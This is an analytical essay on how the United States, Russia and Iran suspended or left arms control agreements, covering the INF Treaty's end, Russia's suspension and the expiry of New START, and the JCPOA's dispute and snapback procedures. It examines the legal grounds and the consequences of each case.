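One procedural objection to the suspension is that Pompeo allowed only 60 days, while the Vienna Convention normally requires a state to wait three months after announcing that it will act on a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law includes the same waiting period. The objection is weak here because the United States had been complaining about the missile for almost six years, in more than 30 meetings according to The White House (2019).

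In practice, the suspension gave the United States a head start of a few months. In March the Pentagon said that it would start making parts for new missiles, work that would have broken the treaty before 2 February. It scheduled the first flight test for August, after the withdrawal took effect. The suspension also left both governments time to change their minds. An article putting the American case in The Moscow Times (2019) pointed out that the United States could revoke its notice of withdrawal and would consider doing so if Russia returned to verifiable compliance. Russia did not destroy the missiles, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

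### Russia suspends in return

President Vladimir Putin announced on 2 February that Russia was also suspending the treaty, a response he called "symmetrical". He approved work on a land-based, intermediate-range hypersonic missile, but said Russia should avoid an expensive arms race. In March he signed a decree that cited American violations as grounds for the suspension, without admitting any of Russia's own.

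Russia hardly needed to suspend the treaty in return. Under the law of treaties, suspending a treaty between two states releases both from performing it towards each other while the suspension lasts. The American suspension had therefore freed Russia to keep producing the 9M729 from the day it took effect, though it did not excuse Russia's earlier conduct. A suspension may persuade a state to stop cheating if it fears what its rival will now build, but it gives little incentive to a state that never wanted the limits.

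Putin's announcement mattered more politically. Russia gave no notice of withdrawal, so it could say the United States had ended the treaty. Its foreign ministry placed responsibility "fully and squarely" on Washington, while NATO said Russia would bear sole responsibility.

### A real breach and another motive

The evidence that Russia broke the treaty is strong. Two American administrations of opposing parties concluded that it had, as did every NATO government. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, complained that the United States and Russia had cancelled an agreement designed for Europe, but she too blamed years of Russian violations. The main weakness in the evidence is that the United States never published its flight data, so outsiders had to trust its account.

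Debris from Russia's later strikes on Ukraine included fragments marked 9M729, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Ukrainian prosecutors said that one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 before hitting a house near Lviv and killing five people. The reported flight makes Russia's claim of a maximum range below 500 kilometres much harder to believe. It does not settle what the missile could do in 2015, because Ukraine is a party to the war and Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019, when no treaty forbade it.

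The United States also had a reason to leave that did not depend on Russia's conduct. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of land-based missiles in the banned ranges. When Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he cited both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. John Bolton, his national security adviser, had argued before taking that post that the United States should treat Russia's breach "as an opportunity to withdraw", because China, North Korea and Iran faced no such limits. American supporters of withdrawal also wanted land-based missiles in Asia to relieve navy ships, which already had other missions.

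The formal notice of February 2019 did not mention China. The United States could probably have cited China's intermediate-range missiles under Article XV, since the treaty banned such missiles and they were therefore closely related to its subject matter. But the INF Treaty mainly protected Europe, and European allies would have resented losing it for the sake of American plans in Asia. They could support a withdrawal based on Russia's violation.

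The deciding motive is harder to identify. The Obama administration had faced the same missile and stayed in the treaty, as had Trump's own administration until October 2018. In early 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage. This suggests that something besides the breach changed American policy. But the violation had also become more serious. The United States had been able to wait for the Soviet Union to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was unfinished. By 2018 Russia had several battalions of the 9M729 in service, and American officials could reasonably doubt that more meetings would remove them.

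Russia could have tested American sincerity by destroying the missiles, which would have forced the United States to remain in the treaty or admit that it was leaving because of China. Russia did not destroy them. The most likely explanation is that the breach was real and gave the United States sufficient grounds to leave, while the wish to counter China made its officials more willing to use them. The stated reason was true but incomplete, so the withdrawal was not a clear case of a pretextual exit.

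Russia had similar doubts about the treaty. As early as 2004, its officials asked whether the United States would agree to leave together, and in 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Later that year, Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to join the treaty, but none did. China still opposed a wider treaty in 2019. The treaty allowed Russia to withdraw openly, citing its neighbours' missiles. Russia instead stayed in and built its banned missile secretly, perhaps because an open exit would have freed the United States from the treaty before Russia's own weapon was ready.

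### The American test and Russia's moratorium

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched Tomahawk from an island off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon confirmed that the test used an Mk-41 launcher but said the system differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that an Mk-41 on land could fire Tomahawks, which was the possibility Russia had complained about, but it did not prove that the Romanian site could.

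In 2019 Putin also declared a unilateral moratorium. Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American missiles of those ranges were deployed there, according to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Putin invited the United States to do the same. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, with four battalions in place according to press accounts in 2019. The moratorium would therefore have allowed Russia to keep missiles that NATO did not have.

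In October 2020 Putin offered a way to check part of his promise. American inspectors could confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russian inspectors could visit the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland. In December 2021 Russia proposed a broader limit, under which neither country would place such missiles where they could hit the other. The United States was willing to discuss restrictions and transparency but broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

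The moratorium depended on the definitions of "deployed" and "region", and Russia kept the power to decide both. In 2024 the US Army took Typhon, a mobile launcher that can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. That summer the United States announced that it would station long-range weapons in Germany for limited periods, and Putin threatened to end the moratorium in response, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). In November, before any such weapons had reached Germany, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

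On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and Russia no longer considered itself bound by it, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. The ministry cited Typhon's presence in the Philippines and Australia. It also complained that the United States had used a common army rocket launcher to test a new missile at a range of more than 499 kilometres, which would have made every launcher of that type illegal under the INF Treaty.

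Russia could fairly argue that Typhon justified deploying missiles in Asia, at least if a launcher sent for exercises counts as deployed. Its argument for Europe was much weaker. The United States had taken a container that could probably fire Tomahawks to a Danish island for an exercise in 2023, and had announced its plans for Germany, but it had not stationed such missiles on the continent. Russia still dropped the moratorium everywhere. Three days before the announcement, Putin had said that mass production of the Oreshnik had begun, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, had said that Belarus was preparing to host it. Russia was therefore already planning a European deployment when it announced the end of the moratorium.

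### Deployments since the moratorium ended

In December 2025 the Russian defence ministry announced that an Oreshnik missile unit had begun combat duty in Belarus (TRT World, *Russia deploys its newest Oreshnik missile system on combat duty in Belarus*). Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, used satellite images to identify the unit's likely base, a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border, and estimated the missile's range at about 3,500 kilometres.

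It was less certain how much had arrived. A Belarusian opposition group of railway workers traced a train of 54 wagons to the area that December but could not tell whether it carried launchers and missiles or only support equipment, according to Dziennik.pl's *Łukaszenka i Putin będą wściekli. Białoruska opozycja dotarła do ściśle tajnych informacji*. In September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the Oreshnik were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's (2026) *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*.

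American deployments have gone furthest in Asia, as those who wanted to counter China had hoped. In February 2026 the United States and the Philippines agreed to deploy more advanced American missile systems in the Philippines, according to The Straits Times' *US to deploy more cutting-edge missile systems to the Philippines* (2026). That spring American forces fired a Tomahawk from the Philippines for the first time, as Znews' *Mỹ lần đầu phóng tên lửa Tomahawk từ Philippines* reported. In May Japan's embassy in Moscow said that Typhon would return to Japan for exercises and then be stored at an American base there, and that this was not a permanent deployment.

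Germany had hoped to host an American unit with Typhon launchers or to buy some for its own army, but both efforts had stalled by May 2026, according to Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*. The American missiles that Putin cited in 2024 when he threatened to end the moratorium had still not reached Germany.

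## New START: Russia's suspension in 2023 and the treaty's expiry

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the only treaty that still limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia suspended it in February 2023, largely because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within its numerical limits. The United States called the suspension invalid and did not suspend the treaty in return. The limits therefore continued without inspections until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

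### What the treaty required

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limited each side to:

- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
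- 1,550 warheads on them, with each bomber counting as one warhead however many it could carry
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not

Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty therefore gave each side 18 inspections a year. In one type, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts did not know which one the inspectors would choose, so a false declaration was risky.

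The parties also exchanged full databases twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and met at least twice a year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the American Journal of International Law's *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

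The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five. President Joe Biden and President Vladimir Putin agreed to the extension in 2021. Article XIV contained the usual supreme-interests clause, which let a party withdraw early if it gave three months' notice and stated its grounds. The treaty had no clause on suspension.

### From the pandemic pause to the suspension

The two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and gave notice of an inspection on 8 August. Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. It said that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from flying to the United States, so only the United States could inspect. In November, Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission shortly before it was due to start, citing the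 "extremely negative situation" in relations with Washington, and then refused to set a new date.

On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach on both counts. Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reports that it had never before accused Russia of breaking New START. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States argued that these were for specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. The commission had to meet within 45 days of the date first proposed, and the treaty made no exception for bad relations. The United States had the better case on both points. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) also denies that anything prevented Russian inspections, stating that Russian inspectors had visas, usable air routes and the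 option of commercial flights.

On 8 February Russia rejected the findings and reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. On 21 February Putin told parliament that Russia was suspending the treaty, but stressed that it was not withdrawing. He said that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and to get into its nuclear facilities, according to JURIST's *Russia suspends participation in US-Russia nuclear arms treaty* (2023). The suspension took effect on 28 February under a law that left the president to decide when to resume participation, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia's participation in New START treaty* (2023) reported.

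The Russian Foreign Ministry explained the suspension in a statement on the day of Putin's speech. It accused the United States of escalating the war in Ukraine and trying to harm Russia in every sphere. It said the United States had given Ukraine technical and intelligence help in attacking Russian bases covered by the treaty, and called it cynical of Washington to demand access to those bases. Drones had struck Engels, a base for Russian heavy bombers, twice in December 2022. The ministry also complained about American missile defences and the British and French arsenals, and accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits.

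Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits for the rest of the treaty's term and to continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It said it could reverse the suspension if the United States made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation". Nobody could have measured whether the United States had met that condition. In 2018, by contrast, the United States had told Russia exactly which missile it had to destroy to save the INF Treaty.

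### Whether Russia could lawfully suspend

The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023 that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by every obligation. According to VOA, Western experts noted that the treaty had no provision for suspension. That alone does not settle whether the suspension was valid, since the INF Treaty had no such provision either and the United States had suspended it over a material breach. Russia also claimed a material breach, along with a fundamental change of circumstances.

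To argue that circumstances had changed, the ministry cited the treaty's preamble, which refers to mutual trust, cooperation and "indivisible security", the idea that neither side should make itself safer at the other's expense. It said the parties would not have signed without these principles. Putin argued that the two sides had drawn up the treaty when they did not see each other as adversaries, according to Armenpress' *Russia suspends key nuclear treaty with US*.

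Relations had changed since 2010, but a change of circumstances can justify suspending a treaty only if it also radically transforms what the treaty requires. Russia's duties to count its warheads, report them and admit inspectors were the same as before. Good relations are also an unlikely basis for an arms control treaty, since rivals need one most. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, while North Vietnam was fighting American forces with Soviet weapons. Finally, a state cannot rely on a change that it caused by its own wrongdoing. The United States was arming Ukraine on such a scale because Russia had invaded it, an act the UN General Assembly had condemned as a violation of the UN Charter.

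Russia's claim of material breach was more specific. To meet the limits, the United States had converted some B-52H bombers to non-nuclear use and disabled four missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. Russia said that it could not reliably verify these conversions, and that the United States had wrongly removed more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count by converting or renaming them. If Russia was right, the breach was serious, because the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, the most the treaty allowed, and including the others would have put it more than 100 over the limit.

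The United States replied that the converted bombers and tubes could no longer use nuclear weapons, that it had shown them to Russia as the treaty required, and that it had agreed to voluntary measures on the submarines. Russia had some reason for concern. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States could reopen the tubes, and in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to do so after the treaty expired. But reopening them would probably take several months, if not years. Russia could also have sent inspectors to check them, but it had not tried to since February 2020.

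Russia had complained about the conversions for years but still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021, so under the Vienna Convention's rule on waiver it had probably lost the right to use them as a ground for suspension. Its complaint about missile defences was weaker still. The preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, but it also stated that current defences did not undermine either side's forces. Russia had declared when it signed that the treaty would survive only if the United States did not expand its defences. Like the American statement of 1972 about the ABM Treaty, this declaration warned of a possible exit but did not bind the other side.

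No court examined either government's claims. On the public evidence, the American view is much stronger, because Russia did not show a material breach and could not easily meet the conditions for invoking changed circumstances.

### Grounds outside the treaty's subject

Russia's main grievance was the war in Ukraine, which New START did not cover. The law of treaties gives almost no support for suspending a treaty over such a grievance. A material breach must be a breach of the treaty itself, so arming Ukraine cannot be one. Even New START's withdrawal clause, which left the decision to the withdrawing state, required events related to the treaty's subject matter. That requirement would mean little if a state could suspend its obligations indefinitely over any serious dispute.

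A countermeasure may respond to a wrong unconnected with the treaty, but Russia did not present its suspension as a countermeasure. To justify it that way, Russia would have had to show that the United States acted unlawfully by arming Ukraine. This would be difficult because international law allows states to help a country defend itself against invasion.

The attacks on bomber bases are harder to dismiss, because the treaty did cover those bombers. A government could reasonably hesitate to admit inspectors from a country it believed was helping to attack the base. But the United States already had the bases' coordinates, which the parties exchanged under the treaty. The State Department also pointed out that the treaty let the host protect its facilities during a visit. The danger might have justified postponing an inspection at Engels, but it does not explain why Russia also stopped sending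 data and notifications or refused to meet in the commission.

Russia could have cited the same attacks as extraordinary events and withdrawn on three months' notice. But withdrawal would have freed the United States to deploy more warheads. By suspending the treaty instead, Russia could keep inspectors out and protest American policy while the American arsenal stayed within the limits. This is probably why it chose suspension, even though the legal grounds were much weaker.

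Russian officials also objected to treating arms control separately from other disputes. In 2023 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the United States was choosing the issues that interested it and pushing aside those that mattered to Russia. The United States had also linked arms control to other disputes in the past. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Senate refused to approve SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But the Senate was deciding whether to accept a treaty, whereas Russia had already accepted New START. A treaty's limits matter most during a crisis, and they will be least dependable then if governments may attach outside conditions after joining.

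### The American countermeasures

The Biden administration chose to withhold part of its own performance and otherwise keep the treaty in operation. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four measures:

- **Data:** On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its twice-yearly database, the United States withheld its own. In May it published its overall totals anyway, which were a small part of the withheld data.
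- **Notifications:** From 1 June it stopped telling Russia about changes in the status or location of its missiles and launchers. Russia had stopped sending such notifications on 28 February.
- **Inspections:** It revoked Russian inspectors' visas, refused their pending applications and cancelled the standing clearances for their aircraft.
- **Telemetry:** It stopped providing the flight data that missiles transmit during test launches.

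The last measure, withholding telemetry, was hardly a countermeasure. The treaty required the parties to exchange telemetry only for a number of launches agreed in the commission, and Russia refused to meet there. The State Department acknowledged that the United States had no duty to hand over the data on its own.

The United States continued to observe the numerical limits and to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements of 1988 and 1989. It told Russia about the countermeasures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

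The United States could easily have reversed its countermeasures by sending the missing database, resuming the notifications and issuing new visas, without dismantling anything. International law requires countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible because they are meant to bring the other state back into compliance, not to replace the obligation. If the United States had instead loaded more warheads onto its missiles, Russia would probably have done the same, and both would have needed months to undo it.

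The countermeasures also protected the American legal position. When the United States suspended the INF Treaty in 2019, it released Russia from its obligations too. The countermeasures left New START in force, so the United States could still insist that Russia was bound by the limits and committed a new violation each time it failed to send data.

The American countermeasures did not persuade Russia to return to compliance. American officials discussed the treaty with Russia in late May 2023, and Moscow "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. This is not surprising, since the United States was withholding information and visits that Russia had already shown it could do without. The countermeasures did achieve the more modest aim given by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, which was to stop Russia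 from benefiting from a treaty that it refused to obey.

### Limits without inspections

The numerical limits largely held. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found with high confidence that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not consider Russia's violations a threat to American national security.

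In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Routine movements can change the total by much more than that. When a submarine's missiles are removed for long-term maintenance, their warheads leave the count until the submarine is rearmed. Rearming a submarine that carries sixteen missiles with four warheads each would add 64. If Russia did exceed the limit in 2024, it may have been by accident or poor timing, but the United States could not tell.

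Under the treaty's procedures, twice-yearly declarations gave American analysts a starting figure for each base, notifications let them update it, and inspectors could check individual missiles. After Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the analysts had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence. The State Department accepted that the treaty's procedures would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of warheads. In December 2024, Russia repeated its promise to keep to the limits but declined to discuss American concerns about them.

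Russia's partial suspension was still less damaging than a withdrawal in 2023 would have been. Both governments knew roughly what the other would deploy, and neither began a large build-up. About twelve years of detailed data helped each side interpret its satellite observations. But the data became less useful every year, and unverified limits would have been much harder to sustain if either side had wanted to test them.

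### Putin's offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries voluntarily keep the numerical limits for at least one year after the treaty expired. He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. President Donald Trump told a reporter that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me". But the United States never formally replied, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026).

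American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi just before the deadline reportedly discussed an informal understanding to observe the treaty's limits for six months. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a new and modernized treaty "rather than extend New START", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The parties had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, so keeping its limits would have required a new arrangement in any case.

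Lavikainen (2026), in *Expiration of New START*, argued that the United States was right not to accept Putin's offer. The limits were set when the United States had to deter only one large nuclear power, and China's growing arsenal meant it now had to deter two. The limits also did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or new systems such as the Poseidon underwater drone. Without inspections, the United States would also have struggled to confirm that Russia was keeping its promise.

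Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on New START, disagreed and warned the Senate that if the United States ignored the offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster. Both countries have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 to its land-based missiles. It could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines, though the theoretical maximum is higher.

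Lavikainen's argument about verification is less persuasive when applied to a one-year promise, because the United States got no inspections by letting the treaty expire either. His argument about China is stronger, but it mainly concerns how many warheads the United States will need over the coming decade. The promise would not have legally bound either government, and most of the American increases would have taken months or years. The United States could therefore have accepted the offer with little military disadvantage and prepared for a larger arsenal in the meantime, though some allies might have taken its acceptance as approval of Russia's suspension.

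### After the treaty

On the day the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the two sides were no longer bound by its limits and were free to choose their next steps. Six days later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep observing the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This is a unilateral promise tied to a rival's conduct, like Russia's earlier moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. Its trigger is clearer than the moratorium's because the limits are numerical, but Russia still decides for itself whether the United States has exceeded them, and it can change its policy at any time.

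The United States has made no matching promise. On 6 February its under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said the country had weapons in reserve that it could deploy on the president's order. He wanted future agreements to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's build-up. China refused to join disarmament negotiations, arguing that the United States and Russia must cut their much larger arsenals first. By October, according to Kommersant, Moscow and Washington had no tacit understanding on nuclear limits and were not holding talks on a new agreement.

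On 19 October Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in China the next month. The following day Peskov called the absence of a treaty "extremely dangerous" and urged a quick start to negotiations, but said they would have to take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but this statement does not limit any weapons.

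## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: a timetable for suspending obligations

Iran concluded a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union on 14 July 2015. Unlike the INF Treaty and New START, the JCPOA had detailed terms on suspension. It set out how a participant could complain, how many days each stage of the dispute could take and what the complainant could do at the end.

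The JCPOA was a political agreement, not a treaty, and its text calls Iran's undertakings "voluntary measures". Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. In return, the other side would lift its nuclear-related sanctions. Six days after the deal was concluded, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed it and set the terms for ending the UN's own sanctions. The Council's decisions are binding, so the terms on UN sanctions had legal force even though the deal itself did not.

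### From complaint to sanctions

Under paragraph 36 of the deal, Iran could complain about any of the other participants, and any of them could complain about Iran. A dispute went through these stages:

1. The complainant refers the issue to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any participant can then send the issue to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside the ministers or instead of them, either side of the dispute can ask for an Advisory Board of three people. Each side appoints one, and the third is independent. The board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days.
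3. The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion for no more than 5 days.
4. If the complainant is still not satisfied and believes that the issue amounts to "significant non-performance", it may stop performing its own commitments, in whole or in part. It may also notify the Security Council.

The accused could not prolong the process alone, because extending either 15-day period required consensus, which included the complainant. The deal set no limit on the number or length of agreed extensions, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) points out. Without extensions, the complainant could act after 35 days.

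Paragraph 36 was as self-judging as a supreme-interests clause, because the complainant decided whether the issue was resolved and how serious it was. But the complainant first had to name a specific failure, hear the response and possibly face an independent opinion that it was wrong. It could also suspend some of its obligations without leaving the deal.

Notifying the Security Council started a second timed procedure, known as snapback, under paragraph 37 of the deal and paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution. Within 30 days the Council had to vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submitted a draft in the first 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, the old UN sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complainant could end the procedure by telling the Council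 that the issue was resolved. If sanctions returned, they would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had properly signed with Iran before then.

### Why Russia and China could not veto the sanctions

Russia or China could have vetoed any ordinary proposal to punish Iran. Under snapback, the Council instead voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, and no member could use a veto to protect Iran. The Council could still "decide otherwise", but that would take another resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could also veto.

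Any one of those three could therefore restore UN sanctions on its own, 65 days after first complaining. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so the sanctions would return well before Iran had enough.

Russia and China agreed to this in advance by voting for the resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously (United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015)). The Council also declared that the Iran deal set no precedent for other states.

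Iran had no veto either, and would have been at a disadvantage if sanctions returned while the limits on its programme remained. Paragraph 37 therefore records Iran's statement that it would treat even a partial return of UN sanctions as grounds to stop performing some or all of its commitments. Paragraph 26 contains the same warning about American and European sanctions and sets no waiting period.

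These statements protected Iran but made snapback risky to use, because a government that invoked it over a modest breach might release Iran from every limit. Snapback also restored only penalties against Iran, so if the United States or the Europeans broke the deal, Iran's only real remedy was to resume the nuclear work the deal was meant to prevent.

### The United States leaves outside the procedure

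On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its sanctions. The United States did not first take a complaint through the dispute procedure, nor did it notify the Security Council. Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, later explained on behalf of the United States that it sent no notification because the resolution did not require one for reimposing American sanctions.

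The United States would have struggled to make a credible complaint. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, and Trump objected largely to the deal's terms, including the expiry of those limits and the lack of limits on missiles. But the procedure did not require the United States to prove its complaint. If it had complained on the day it left, it could have forced the UN sanctions back by mid-July, and nobody could have disputed that it was a participant.

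American sanctions, fully restored by 5 November 2018, also exposed foreign banks and companies to penalties if they did business with Iran. Most large European firms chose to keep their access to the American market, so the European governments could not deliver the trade Iran had expected, even though they stayed in the deal. In July 2018, the remaining participants had made eleven commitments to preserve Iran's economic benefits. Iran says the Europeans' share of these produced no practical results.

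The dispute timetable could not delay a participant that chose not to use it, and the deal imposed no penalty for leaving. The participant with the most economic power could therefore withdraw most of Iran's benefits by itself, immediately and without giving evidence.

### Iran cuts back in steps

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) states that Iran invoked the procedure in paragraph 36 in a letter of 10 May 2018, two days after the United States announced its withdrawal. The Joint Commission met on 25 May and the ministers on 6 July, both at Iran's request. Iran did not begin to stop performing some of its commitments until 8 May 2019, a year after the American exit.

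Iran announced reductions in its compliance about every sixty days, which gave the Europeans time to offer economic help. It first renounced the limits on its stockpiles, then the limit on enrichment, then the restrictions on research. By November 2019 it had 372.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 4.5 per cent. Iran cited paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal and described its steps as gradual, proportionate and reversible.

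The Europeans replied that the other participants had never recognised Iran's use of the procedure in 2018. Iran answered that paragraph 36 does not require recognition, and that if it did, the Europeans' own later complaint would be invalid for the same reason. Iran has the better reading. It hardly needed paragraph 36, because the United States had done what Iran warned against in paragraph 26.

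Iran could easily have reversed its early steps by diluting or exporting the extra uranium, but the later steps were harder to reverse. By May 2025 it had 8,413.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 28 times the limit, including 408.6 kilograms at 60 per cent. Before the deal it had enriched to no more than 20 per cent. It had also gained experience with advanced centrifuges, which could not be undone, and had stopped the deal's monitoring, so the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made. Paragraph 36 set no limit on a complainant's response, so Iran could cite it both for its first, measured protest and later as its programme moved much closer to a weapon.

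Britain, France and Germany made their own complaint about Iran on 14 January 2020. The participants extended the first 15-day stage within days, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The short deadline was of little use to the Europeans because they did not want to reach the next stage. They wanted to save the deal, and going to the Security Council would probably have ended it.

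### The American attempt of 2020

On 20 August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. It said this notification triggered snapback.

Craft set out the American legal case. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States in its list of "JCPOA participants". Paragraph 11 gives any "JCPOA participant State" the right to notify the Council and does not require that state to be carrying out the deal. Craft argued that the drafters knew how to narrow the group, because they had excluded the European Union by adding the word "State", and that only the Council could change the list. She also argued that the United States had not forfeited the right by breaking a legal obligation, since the deal was not legally binding.

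Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members rejected the claim, arguing mainly that a state that had announced the end of its participation was no longer a participant. The wording supported the American case more than many critics admitted, and the drafters could have prevented it by adding the word "current". But paragraph 10 lists the participants in order to encourage them to settle disputes through the deal's procedures, which the United States had abandoned. The deal also required a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust those procedures. It would also be strange for a state to keep the power to enforce an agreement that it had been able to leave because the agreement was not binding.

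The Council's president took no action, and nobody put the required draft to a vote. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government carried on as before. A UN report republished by Iran Watch records that the remaining participants considered Resolution 2231 "fully in force". The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

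The drafters made the sanctions automatic once a valid notification arrived, but gave no one the authority to decide whether a notification was valid. In 2020 that question was settled because the United States was almost alone in considering its notification valid.

### The European trigger of 2025

The right to use snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old sanctions had already returned. Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran took steps to meet their immediate concerns, but Iran insisted that the resolution expire on time.

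On 28 August the three governments notified the Council in a letter (transmitted in Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*). The governments' letter listed Iran's breaches, with figures from the IAEA's reports, and described more than five years of attempts to resolve them.

South Korea, as president of the Council, submitted the draft to continue the relief (Amiri, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, 2025). On 19 September only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against it, and two abstained (Reuters, *UN Security Council blocks bid to end Iran sanctions*, 2025). The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal and the resolution for six months, and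 lost by the same margin (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York.

The timetable worked as its drafters intended on this occasion. Russia and China opposed the sanctions but could neither block nor postpone them. Iran also had a month's notice of exactly when the sanctions would return, and knew that an agreement with the Europeans could prevent their return.

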